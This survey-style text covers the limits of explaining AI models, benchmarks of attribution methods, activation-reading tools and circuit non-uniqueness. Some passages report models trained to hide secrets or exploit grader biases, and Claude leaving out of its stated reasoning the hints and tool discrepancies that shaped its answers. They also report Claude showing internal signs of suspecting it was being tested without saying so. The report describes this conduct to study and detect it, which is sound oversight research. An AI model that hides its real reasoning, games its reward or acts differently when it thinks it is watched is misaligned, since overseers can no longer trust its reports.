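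Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that four things can't all be true: the environment is complex, the model performs well, people can understand the explanation, and the explanation is fully faithful. An explanation is fully faithful if a fixed program could use it to calculate the model's probability for any output, as precisely as we like. Since understanding is hard to define, they rely on a necessary condition for it, that the explanation is short.

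Their inequality, leaving out smaller terms, is

$$\mathbb{E}[\log \text{perplexity}] + \text{length of the explanation} \;\gtrsim\; \mathbb{E}_{X,Y}\left[C(Y \mid X)\right]$$

A good model has low perplexity because it assigns high probability to the correct outputs. $C(Y \mid X)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces the correct output $Y$ from the input $X$, and its average measures how complex the environment is. If the environment is complex and the model is good, the explanation has to be long.

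Data compression gives an intuition for this. A fully faithful explanation lets us calculate the model's probabilities, which we can use to encode the correct output. The more probability the model gives that output, the shorter the encoding. The explanation and the encoding together are enough to reproduce the output, so their combined length can't be much less than the length of the shortest program that produces it.

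The inequality is weaker than its summary in words suggests. A program can always produce an output by printing it, so $C(Y \mid X)$ can't be much greater than the length of the output. For a yes-or-no decision about a loan, the inequality requires almost nothing. Even for an output of 10,000 bits, it can't require an explanation much longer than a page of text. It can show that an explanation is too long for anyone to read only if the output is very long, such as a detailed image, or if we count many outputs as one. Rao's theorem is more relevant to the bank, because it concerns the model's behaviour over all inputs.

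Suzuki and Wang conclude that for systems such as chatbots and image generators, people should give up on full faithfulness and explain the parts of the model's behaviour that matter for the application. Jacovi and Goldberg made a similar suggestion without a theorem, which was to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful.

### What kind of impossibility?

The no free lunch theorem supports only the claim that no method is best for everything, which is much weaker than the claim that no method is good for a particular purpose. The theorem still allows a best explanation for each neighbourhood of inputs. Someone who wants to know the effect of a £1,000 raise and someone who wants to know the effect of doubling her income can both get good answers, though the answers may differ.

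Bilodeau and colleagues come closer to the stronger claim, because they show that a family of popular methods isn't guaranteed to work for a common purpose. But we can still achieve that purpose by running the model again. Fokkema and colleagues show that no method can always give helpful advice if it must offer a single option and never change it abruptly when the input changes slightly. Their result still allows a method that offers a list of options. In both cases, the refused applicant can still find out what to change.

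The results about complexity do rule out using a short explanation to predict everything a model does, if the model's behaviour is too complicated to compress. Such a model can't have an ideal explanation if an ideal explanation must be both simple and fully faithful. It could still be explained by a universal method, whose explanations only have to be good enough for the people who use them. The results also don't establish how unfaithful a short explanation must be, because Rao's theorem would hold even if the explanation's only wrong prediction were for an input that never occurs.

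The theorems also differ in which explanations they cover. Those about completeness apply only to feature attribution. The no free lunch theorem covers any simplified stand-in for the model, such as a small decision tree. The short proof about correlated features would also work for a ranking of training examples.

| Result | What it excludes | Explanations covered | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No free lunch | One simple stand-in that approximates a complex model well in every neighbourhood | Simplified stand-ins, including most feature attributions | Choose the neighbourhood first |
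| Complete and linear attributions | A guarantee of beating chance when inferring nearby behaviour from them | Feature attribution | Run the model on nearby inputs |
| Completeness against weak dependence | One number per feature that reflects only the local formula and also accounts for the output | Feature attribution | Give numbers to the network's constants too |
| Recourse against robustness | A single direction of change that always helps and never jumps | Feature attribution and counterfactual explanations | List several options |
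| Correlated features | One total ranking that is faithful to every retrained model | Rankings | Allow ties, or explain one model |
| Complexity gap | An explanation simpler than the model that matches it on every input | All | Match the model on the inputs that occur |
| Performance against full faithfulness | A short, fully faithful explanation of a good model in a complex environment | All | Explain only the behaviour that matters |

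## Does any one method work across models, data and tasks?

Most of the impossibility theorems concern worst cases, so one explanation method might still do well on the models and data that people use. Researchers have tested this by running many methods on the same models and ranking the results. A universal method should rank near the top whatever the model, data or task, although a high rank can't show that its explanations are ideal.

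### Ranking the attribution methods

*OpenXAI* (2022) gave researchers a shared set of datasets, explanation methods, metrics and public leaderboards. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) compared 17 methods using 20 metrics, 11 of them for faithfulness. It covered ordinary images, three-dimensional medical scans and point clouds (sets of points in space that record an object's shape), with three datasets and three network designs for each kind of data.

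The table gives the median rank of three methods over the 11 faithfulness metrics, where 1 is best. LRP attention combines a transformer's attention weights with a rule for passing credit back through the network.

| Method | Images (17 methods) | Scans (17 methods) | Point clouds (14 methods) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 16 | 9 | 6 |
| Gradient × input | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| LRP attention | 6 | 3 | 13 |

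LIME ranked near the bottom on images but had the best average rank of any method on point clouds. An image must be divided into patches before LIME can explain it, and the results depend heavily on how well the patches fit the picture.

Klein and colleagues recommend starting with Expected Gradients (another name for Grad-SHAP), which averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines. They say it consistently ranks among the best for faithfulness and robustness, but in their own results its average faithfulness rank on point clouds was 8.0 out of 14. On images, it ranked last on all three metrics of simplicity, although Klein and colleagues distrust those metrics, which treat every pixel separately and so penalise maps that highlight one clear region. None of the 18 earlier studies they reviewed had tested Expected Gradients, so none of them could have recommended it.

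Within one kind of data, the rankings of methods changed little between datasets or network designs. The main exceptions were GradCAM and its relatives, and LRP, which needs different rules for transformers. A hospital that finds a good method for one image classifier therefore has some reason to try it on another, but much less reason to try it on three-dimensional scans. The rankings also depended on the metric. For four of the methods, the metrics' rankings agreed significantly more than random rankings would in only about 27% of cases. Klein and colleagues left out text because its separate methods and metrics would make a comparison with images impractical.

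### The case against task-agnostic explanation

In *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, Chaszczewicz (2023) argues that explanation methods tend to go through the same three stages. First, researchers show that a new method works in a simple setting. Then more thorough tests reveal serious faults. Finally, further tests contradict one another, and practitioners can't tell which version to use or when to trust it.

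Her first two examples are the disputes over heat maps and attention weights. Researchers judged heat maps mostly by eye before anyone thought to test them by scrambling the networks. Some researchers concluded that attention weights explain a model better on some language tasks than on others.

Her third example is graph neural networks, which process graphs such as molecules, where atoms are joined by bonds. GNNExplainer (2019) searches for the small part of a graph that drives a prediction. Its developers tested it by planting a shape, such as a house, in a random graph and checking whether the method found it. Faber and colleagues objected in 2021 that the network might not use the planted shape. For example, it could predict class A unless it detects the shape that indicates class B. A faithful explanation of a class A prediction would then leave out the class A shape and fail the test.

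Researchers later compared the graph methods on better data. Chaszczewicz reports these results:

| Data | What did best |
|---|---|
| Artificial graphs designed to avoid the earlier faults | SubgraphX, a method made for graphs |
| Three real datasets, modified so that each case has one right explanation | Gradient methods |
| Ten real datasets with no known right explanation | The plain gradient |
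| A different group of real datasets | SubgraphX |
| Malware analysis | Gradient methods |
| A second collection of artificial graphs | No consistent winner; results varied with the dataset and network design |

The researchers who used the ten real datasets turned their results into a decision tree for choosing a method. When they tried it on a new dataset, the best method was one the tree never recommended.

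Tests with people can be just as inconsistent. In two studies, the same group of experts received explanations while looking for fraudulent card payments. The first study found that explanations worked better than the model's output alone. The second, with a slightly different set-up, found no significant difference. Chaszczewicz concludes that researchers should develop each method for a particular task and test it on that task.

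Her evidence shows that nobody has found one method that is reliable for every task, but not that there can't be one. The graph studies changed the data, networks, metrics and methods at once, so it is hard to know why the best methods differed. Klein and colleagues varied these things separately. Their results support Chaszczewicz when the kind of data changes, but are more encouraging when it stays the same.

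In comparisons of internal analysis, the best method also varies by task. *AxBench* (2025) tested ways of detecting a concept in a language model's activations and ways of steering the model, or changing what it writes. Asking for the change in the prompt worked best for steering. For detection, one of the best methods was to subtract the average activation without the concept from the average with it. Sparse autoencoders did poorly at both tasks.

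In the *Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (2025), the best methods for finding circuits were different from the best method for finding where a network stores a particular variable. *SAEBench* (2025) compared more than 200 sparse autoencoders and found that those with better scores on the usual metrics weren't reliably more useful in practice.

### Activation Oracles

The most general candidate for a universal method may be a language model that reads another model's activations and describes them in plain words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer any question about a set of activations. The procedure has four steps:

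1. Run the target model on a prompt and record its activations, usually from a layer halfway through.
2. Write a question for the oracle, such as "What is the secret word?", with one placeholder symbol in front of it for each recorded activation.
3. While the oracle processes the question, add each recorded activation $v_i$ to the oracle's own activation $h_i$ at the matching placeholder, after scaling it to the same length:

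$$h_i' = h_i + \|h_i\|\,\frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}$$

4. Let the oracle write its answer.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues made the oracle by training a copy of the target model on about a million examples. Some were questions about hidden instructions that the target had received, and some were yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, the oracle had to give the words just before or after the recorded activations.

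The oracles were tested on models that other researchers had trained to hide something. One group of models hinted at a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On three of four such tasks, the oracles matched or beat the best alternative of any kind, and unlike the older methods, they didn't need adapting to each task. But they often guessed wrongly, because they weren't trained to express doubt.

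Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda got worse results on tasks closer to practical safety work in *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (2026). When they asked the oracles about a model's reasoning on problems in mathematics, physics and logic, 49.4% of the answers were vague or generic. They also suspected that the oracles were often recovering the nearby text from the activations and answering from that. That would be like explaining the bank's decision by reconstructing the application form and guessing how a bank would respond to it. The guess might be right, but the applicant would learn nothing from it about the bank's network.

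To test this, the researchers gave a model some problems with all the necessary information and others missing a crucial fact. They then selected phrases that appeared in its reasoning in both cases, such as "That means we only need to". The oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases and never identified the missing fact. It did better when the researchers added a small "pirate" signal to a model's activations, detecting something odd before the change was visible in the model's writing.

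*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) found that some of the poor results came from a bias towards answering "no". On one test for sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear, an oracle was right only 50% of the time. Yet its confidence in "yes" relative to "no" separated sycophantic cases from the others well, scoring 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Better training questions and activations from several layers raised the average score on the paper's tests from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance.

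The improved oracles still often gave made-up answers. On the secret-word task, asking each question ten times and keeping only answers that came up at least eight times raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but left more than 80% of cases without an answer. On narrow tasks, the oracles could match a simple probe but never significantly beat it.

### Natural Language Autoencoders

An oracle's answer depends on someone knowing what to ask. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the question. Their method uses two networks. The first, the verbalizer, turns an activation $h$ into a few short paragraphs of text. The second, the reconstructor, sees only this text and tries to produce the original activation. If its attempt is $\hat{h}$ and the average activation is $\bar{h}$, the quality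 of the reconstruction is

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

FVE stands for "fraction of variance explained". A score of 1 means the reconstruction is perfect, and 0 means it is no better than always guessing the average activation. During training, the verbalizer gets a higher reward when the reconstructor's output is closer to the original activation.

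This formula doesn't require the text to be readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both networks on summaries written by the language model Claude, and penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from where it started. Some early attempts without the summaries produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. Training on the summaries alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

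In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The verbalizer's text for the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, converted both versions of the text back into activations, and added the difference to Claude's activation. About half the time, Claude then rhymed with "mouse" or "house". Barez and colleagues require this kind of intervention, and the result suggests that the text described something Claude was using.

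The autoencoders also helped in an audit. Other researchers had trained a model to exploit known biases in the system that graded its answers, for example by putting chocolate in recipes. AI agents that could read the autoencoder's text discovered this motive without seeing the training data, while sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. The text didn't help the agents find significantly more of the individual quirks, but it helped them see what the quirks had in common.

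#### How much do they invent?

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked explanations from four autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had released. Between 76% and 93% of the specific claims in these explanations were either unsupported or contradicted by the text that the target model was reading. For example, one source text gave the real name of a singer called Jonn Hart as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation gave him several names, including Kristopher Ellis and Tracy Ellzell.

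Yet the explanations contained useful information. A language model given only an explanation could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. One reason is that the theme is often right even when the details are wrong. In one example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the passage was about Korean historical records, and the explanation named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. They recommend reading explanations for themes, and trusting a claim more if it recurs in the explanations of neighbouring words.

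These figures measure agreement with the text, which isn't quite the same as faithfulness to the model. A claim that Claude was planning to write "rabbit" would have no support in the text so far, but it could still be true. Claims about what the text says are easy to check, but we have no such check for claims about what the model was thinking, so we don't know the error rate for the claims we most want to know about.

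More training doesn't solve the problem of invented details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their rate stayed roughly flat during training, and it rose when Lek and colleagues retrained three autoencoders. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that the reward doesn't penalise a false detail if the reconstructor can still recover the activation.

In another experiment in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Lek and colleagues started some autoencoders with deliberately bad guesses, such as that a baking recipe was about dogs. They report that autoencoders with different starting points reconstructed activations about equally well, even though some of their explanations were much less plausible. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that the explanation is right.

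The reward can also give no credit for true information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The explanation "north or south" rules out half the possibilities. But north and south average to zero, as do all four directions, so the reconstructor's best guess is no more accurate and the explanation gets no reward. Lek and colleagues designed a different reward that credits such information. It kept much of the gain in usefulness while limiting the growth in invented claims.

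Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, substantially reduced false claims about the text by directly rewarding true claims in a short final phase of training. But when they used the same reward throughout training, the explanations became vague and full of hedges.

#### Do the explanations help people predict behaviour?

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether these tools can show what would have changed a model's behaviour. They collected unexpected responses to ordinary prompts, edited the prompts, and measured the effect. In one case, the model Gemma misdescribed the function randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

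They then asked an AI agent to predict whether such edits would change the behaviour. Activation Oracles, Natural Language Autoencoders and sparse autoencoders all failed to make its predictions better than those it could make from the transcript alone. This was true for both target models and for predictors from three companies. The tools' outputs usually included both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. The Natural Language Autoencoder's text explicitly gave the cause in only 0.6% of the cases where an edit changed the behaviour.

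Woodward's standard is that a good explanation shows what would happen if things were different. By that standard, the tools added nothing when the task was to predict the effect of a changed prompt. They had done well in audits of models deliberately trained to hide a secret, but that success didn't carry over to this task. The failure fits Chaszczewicz's three stages, which these methods have passed through in about a year.

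### A model's own written reasoning

Reading what a model writes about its own reasoning is simpler than using an Activation Oracle, and Bauer and colleagues note that it gives the same insight in many settings. But the text can omit something that determined the model's answer.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number after showing it a line of code that rewarded even ones. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the line of code, it always gave an odd number, so the code was affecting its answer. The behaviour was fragile, though, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Claude's public interface.

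In another case, they rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Claude reported 491 without saying that the tool had returned a different number. Its answer was correct, but a user would have wrongly assumed that it came from the tool.

They also used autoencoders to look for signs that Claude suspected it was being tested. These signs appeared in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 Claude never expressed suspicion in writing. This is weaker evidence, because the autoencoders' output can also be made up. However, the signs became more common when the researchers strengthened Claude's internal representation of being tested, and less common when they weakened it.

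Karvonen, Ong and colleagues also found unfaithful reasoning in response to ordinary prompts. They tried to address this by training models to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change their answer. The models got considerably better at this, even on kinds of test they hadn't been trained on. Training them to write open-ended explanations had mixed results.

Narrow tests can make such training look more successful than it is. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues cite a finding by Hase and Potts that one method gained 35 percentage points on prompts with a planted hint but only 2 on more general questions.

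### Is plain language a universal method?

Plain language can express almost any kind of explanation, but the explanations still come from different methods. One letter could give the refused applicant an attribution for her income, a counterfactual about her debts and a description of the bank's formula. The bank would have to calculate the attribution, test the counterfactual and print the formula, and it could word any of them clearly and still get it wrong.

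Even within one method, the best settings depend on what we want to find. Bazzani and Mossing found that some secret words were easier to recover from an early layer than from the layer used to train their autoencoder. Averaging activations over many words made it harder to find a secret word, because the signal was concentrated in one place, but easier to detect a model inventing facts, because that signal was spread over a whole passage. Longer training made the autoencoder better at recovering secret words but worse at revealing how a model had solved a mathematics problem.

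An autoencoder also works best on the model it was trained for. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, reused one on lightly retrained versions of the same model and found a noticeable loss of quality only for the largest model they tried. Transfer between different models is harder. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* (2026) reports that one model's reconstructor can use another model's explanations, but with a loss in performance equal to about 20% to 60% of the gain from the main phase of training.

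Starting again for each model takes a lot of computing. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the main phase took Fraser-Taliente and colleagues a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. Reading every word of a transcript becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens.

Both methods also require a target model that can write. The oracle, the verbalizer and the reconstructor all start as copies of the target and get their ability to use language from it. The bank's loan-scoring network takes a few numbers and returns a score, so a copy of it couldn't describe anything in words.

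## Does looking inside the model yield a single true explanation?

A network performs one definite sequence of calculations on each input. If researchers could describe that sequence correctly in terms people understand, the description should settle the arguments that attributions and rationales leave open. Much of mechanistic interpretability rests on this hope, which depends on identifiability, meaning that the evidence and the stated criteria single out one explanation. Anyone with access can read the network's parameters, but researchers want a much simpler algorithm and an account of where in the network it runs, and several such explanations might fit equally well.

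### Finding a mechanism and testing it

Suppose a bank wants to check every application where two credit bureaus disagree. It trains a small network to flag an applicant when exactly one bureau reports missed payments, a function that computer scientists call XOR. At least two simple algorithms calculate it:

- At least one bureau reports missed payments, but not both.
- Only bureau 1 reports missed payments, or only bureau 2 does.

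They always give the same answer but reach it through different intermediate facts. It seems natural to ask which one the network uses.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes two strategies for working out how a network produces its outputs. In the first, researchers locate a circuit that still gives the network's outputs when everything else is removed, then work out what each part of it calculates. A large network has too many possible circuits to try them all, so researchers usually test one part at a time. They run the model on a normal input and on a corrupted one, such as the same sentence with its crucial words replaced. Then they rerun the normal input, but give one connection its value from the corrupted run. If the output hardly changes, they leave that connection out of the circuit.

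The other strategy starts with an algorithm and searches the network for it. An algorithm is causally aligned with a network if interventions on the two have matching effects. To test the first algorithm above, we could take one applicant with a clean record at both bureaus and another with missed payments at bureau 2 only. The algorithm flags only the second applicant. But if we change its intermediate value "at least one" from no to yes for the first applicant, it flags her too. We therefore find the activations that supposedly store this value, copy them from the second applicant's run into the first's, and see whether the network now flags the first applicant. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps that have the predicted effect:

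$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{network's output after swap } n = \text{algorithm's output after swap } n\right]$$

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops the theory behind this test, and warns against "just-so" stories that have no connection to the model's internal workings.

A network may spread an intermediate value over many units, so researchers usually allow a mapping that recombines the activations before looking for the value. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) give an example in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. Given two pairs of objects, a network had to answer yes if the objects matched in both pairs or in neither, and no if they matched in only one. Researchers suspected that it first compared the objects within each pair and then compared the two results. They couldn't find this algorithm by assigning units to its steps,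 but they found it after rotating the space of activations, a simple linear mapping.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network to calculate XOR and gave it only six hidden units so that they could try every circuit. They found 85 that reproduced the network's outputs perfectly.

Each circuit also had many interpretations. Suppose a unit adds up the bureaus' reports, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. If we count an activation of 1 or 2 as a yes, the unit detects whether at least one bureau reports missed payments. If we count only 2 as a yes, it detects whether both do. An interpretation counted as valid if labels chosen this way were consistent throughout the circuit. The 85 circuits had an average of about 536 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

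Starting from the algorithm didn't yield a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues tested only two algorithms for calculating XOR on this network, and both had an IIA of 1. Between them, the two algorithms fitted the network in 159 different ways.

Some of this variety comes from requiring every unit to be a logic gate. If researchers could describe a unit as counting the reports, they wouldn't have to choose between "at least one" and "both". But the number of circuits would stay the same, because a circuit qualifies on its outputs alone, before anyone labels its parts.

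Larger networks had more possible explanations. When Méloux and colleagues increased each hidden layer from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. The circuit counts are underestimates because the search skipped the largest circuits.

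Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. The number stopped falling at about four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They couldn't search the earlier layers, but any valid circuit there could be joined to each of the 3,209.

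### When any algorithm fits any network

Testing whether an algorithm is causally aligned with a network requires a mapping between them, and a powerful enough mapping can itself create the alignment. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the mapping is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task is perfectly aligned with any network that solves it. The proof's main conditions are that different inputs never produce identical activations, that every layer has some activations leading to each possible output, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

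If no two inputs share the same activations, the activations identify the input. A complicated mapping can then compute the value the algorithm would have at that point, even if the network never calculates it. When we change that value, the mapping can select new activations that make the network give the output the algorithm would give. The interventions all succeed because of the mapping, so their success isn't evidence that the network runs the algorithm.

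Geiger and colleagues compare this problem to arguments by Hilary Putnam and John Searle that the claim that a physical system carries out a computation is trivial if "carrying out a computation" is defined naively. Philosophers responded by requiring the system's causes and effects to match the computation's, but Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that this requirement isn't enough to solve the problem.

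Their experiments suggest that the problem also arises in practice. On the task with two pairs of objects, they compared linear mappings with non-linear ones, which used a second trained neural network. With linear mappings, the expected algorithm fitted the early layers much better than the last one, and this difference seemed to show where the network made its comparisons. With non-linear mappings, the algorithm fitted every layer almost perfectly, and it reached an IIA of over 80% even on networks with random parameters.

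They also tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". A simple algorithm for choosing the name reached an IIA of 100% on untrained models, which can't do the task. The theorem assumes the network solves the task, so it doesn't cover these models, but the non-linear mapping could supply the computation they lacked.

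The search failed for an algorithm that just copied the first object. Accuracy stayed at about 50%, roughly the same as guessing. Sutter and colleagues suspect their mapping network was too small. Geiger and colleagues say such networks couldn't learn the required mappings, but this seems to be true only of that algorithm.

Restricting the mapping to linear functions avoids most of this problem. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the linear alignment became nearly perfect only as the model learned the task, while the most powerful mapping was nearly perfect from the start. But linear mappings sometimes achieved a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task themselves. They could also miss variables that a model stores non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that store sequences this way, though they know of no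 causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly.

Requiring the mapping to be linear assumes an answer to how networks store information, which is one of the things researchers want to discover, but allowing any mapping makes the test too easy to pass. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled compromise.

### Different circuits, same function

Small networks trained on logic gates may not be the only models with several circuits for the same task. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) cites a study by Chen and colleagues that found structurally different circuits for the same task in large language models, all sparse and faithful. This leaves open whether such circuits also work differently.

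Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task. A Pythia model reads a sequence of random words such as A B C D, then some other words, then A B C again, and has to predict D. The researchers made five versions of the task, four with words from different frequency bands and one with a mixture. They extracted three circuits for each version from each of five models, 75 in all.

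The circuits differed considerably. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, only 21–27% of the connections found for a given version appeared in all three of its circuits. Circuits for different versions overlapped slightly less than circuits for the same version, so a researcher who had extracted only one circuit for each version might have concluded that the model copies rare and common words through different mechanisms.

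Makou and colleagues tested this conclusion in several ways:

- They took the connections that appeared in only one version's circuits and added them to the connections common to all five. The additions helped with the other versions 81–97% as much as with their own.
- They kept only the connections found in at least three of the five versions. In every model but the smallest, these gave at least 99% of the full circuits' performance.
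- They swapped activations between runs on rare and common words. In every model but the smallest, the output followed the swapped activations at least 94% of the time.

They also trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed that the rules used different components. Their tests detected this difference, so insensitive tests alone don't explain why they found none in Pythia.

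In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92% accurate on more common words, but circuits from the two more common bands were only 72% accurate on rarer words. Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to the rare-word circuits being larger and containing most of the connections in the common-word circuits. In a second task, matching verbs to singular or plural subjects, the circuits again differed in structure and largely transferred, but the common-word circuits mostly transferred better than the rare-word ones.

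Their results also depended on how strictly they tested a circuit. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including connections that the search rejected. This raised the apparent accuracy of the connections shared by all five versions by up to 85 percentage points. With only the selected connections, the shared ones gave just 14% of the full circuits' accuracy in the largest model, so they were far from sufficient for the task that all five circuits performed.

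The paper's title therefore needs some qualification. There is good evidence that the 75 circuits perform the same function, and the components they share include the attention heads that earlier researchers had linked to copying. But Méloux and colleagues found that even one circuit can have many interpretations, so more than one algorithm may describe how these circuits work.

### How many neurons does an answer need?

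Yavuz asked a narrower question about groups of neurons, the individual units in a model's layers. Goodfire, a company that studies model internals, had removed 18 neurons from a large language model. The model then answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Simba" instead of "Scar". Removing 18 random neurons had no such effect. This shows that the group affected the answer, but not that all 18 neurons were needed or that no other group would have had the same effect.

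Yavuz tested smaller models on two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" For each question, he selected 12 influential neurons and replaced their activations with the ones they had when the model was given only the first step, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" He counted the answer as changed if the model preferred "Simba" to "Scar". Twelve neurons have only $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ subsets, so he could test every subset.

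| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Answer changed by all 12 neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Of these, answer also changed by each of two groups with no neuron in common | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Smallest group that changed the *Lion King* answer | 4 neurons | 8 neurons | 7 neurons |

Random groups of 12 never changed an answer. But for 17 of the 28 questions where the full group did change the answer, two separate parts of it would each have been enough.

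This happened more often when the model was unsure. Yavuz measured confidence by how strongly the model originally preferred the right answer. Separate groups worked for 13 of the 15 less confident answers but only 4 of the 13 more confident ones. Similarly, a loan applicant one point short of the cut-off can reach it through any of several small changes, while one 15 points short has fewer ways to get there. Some of the apparent non-uniqueness may therefore arise because doubtful answers are easy to change. The evidence is tentative, because the study is small and Yavuz chose the dividing line between confident and unconfident answers after seeing some of the data.

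Another of his experiments shows that researchers can misread a group of neurons that passes the usual checks. He found 12 neurons that affected a model's answers about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals also did almost nothing. The neurons carried a nearly constant signal that the model relied on for every question, which a comparison with random neurons could not have revealed. There was therefore no evidence that they stored anything about Paris in particular.

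### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. In a standard analysis of the scans, parts of the salmon's brain appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The scanner took so many separate measurements that some matched the photographs by chance, and the researchers hadn't corrected for this.

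*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that research on network internals has a similar weakness, and proposes a control like the randomisation checks for heat maps. Researchers should run the same analysis on networks with random parameters and count how often these do at least as well as the trained one. With $B$ random networks, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that do at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

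The paper tries this with probes on BERT, an earlier language model, and 100 random versions of it. Probes on every layer of the trained model did better than guessing at telling positive film reviews from negative ones, but none did significantly better than probes on the random versions. For identifying parts of speech, only probes on the trained model's middle layers beat those on the random versions. The other layers may still contain information about grammar, but much of it was already in the numbers that represent each word at the start. Comparing probes with those on random networks, instead of with guessing, avoids crediting the trained network with that information.

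This control catches explanations of mechanisms that don't exist. It doesn't help when several explanations fit a real mechanism equally well, which the paper considers the deeper problem. It therefore proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would first specify which questions about the network an explanation has to answer, what forms it may take and how to measure its errors. Its overall error is then

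$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\left[D\big(q(\text{network}),\, S_e(q)\big)\right]$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution of questions, $q(\text{network})$ is the true answer to question $q$, $S_e(q)$ is the answer that explanation $e$ gives, and $D$ measures the difference between the two answers. If only one permitted explanation has the lowest error, the task is identifiable. If several tie, researchers should report all of them, as they would report a range of plausible effects from a clinical trial.

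The paper denies that a network has one correct explanation for all purposes. But once researchers have chosen which questions an explanation should answer, what forms it can take and how to measure its error, it is a matter of fact which explanations do best. People who believe that a network runs one true algorithm can accept this approach, because they also need evidence that distinguishes that algorithm from the alternatives.

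### Is the lack of a unique explanation a problem?

One reply is that the extra explanations are harmless. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Méloux and colleagues accept that someone who only wants to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation.

Whether the redundancy is harmless depends on how people use the explanation. In an example adapted from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a bank's network has two internal units, A and B, which each copy a credit bureau's record. The network refuses a loan if either unit is on. A circuit containing only A predicts every decision correctly, as does one containing only B. But if the bureau's records turn out to be unreliable and the bank disables A to stop the network from using them, its decisions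 stay the same, because B still carries the same information. Researchers have seen language models compensate similarly for disabled components, and they call this the "hydra effect".

Another reply is that stricter tests would rule out more explanations. In this example, we can switch one unit on for an applicant with a clean record and compare the result with what each circuit predicts.

| | Normal decisions | Clean record, A switched on | Clean record, B switched on |
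|---|---|---|---|
| The network | | Refuse | Refuse |
| Circuit with A only | All correct | Refuse | Lend |
| Circuit with B only | All correct | Lend | Refuse |
| Circuit with A and B | All correct | Refuse | Refuse |

Only the circuit with both units survives. Preferring the simplest explanation wouldn't have found it, because A alone and B alone are equally simple. More generally, if some permitted explanation answers every question exactly, adding questions can rule out other explanations but can't introduce new ones.

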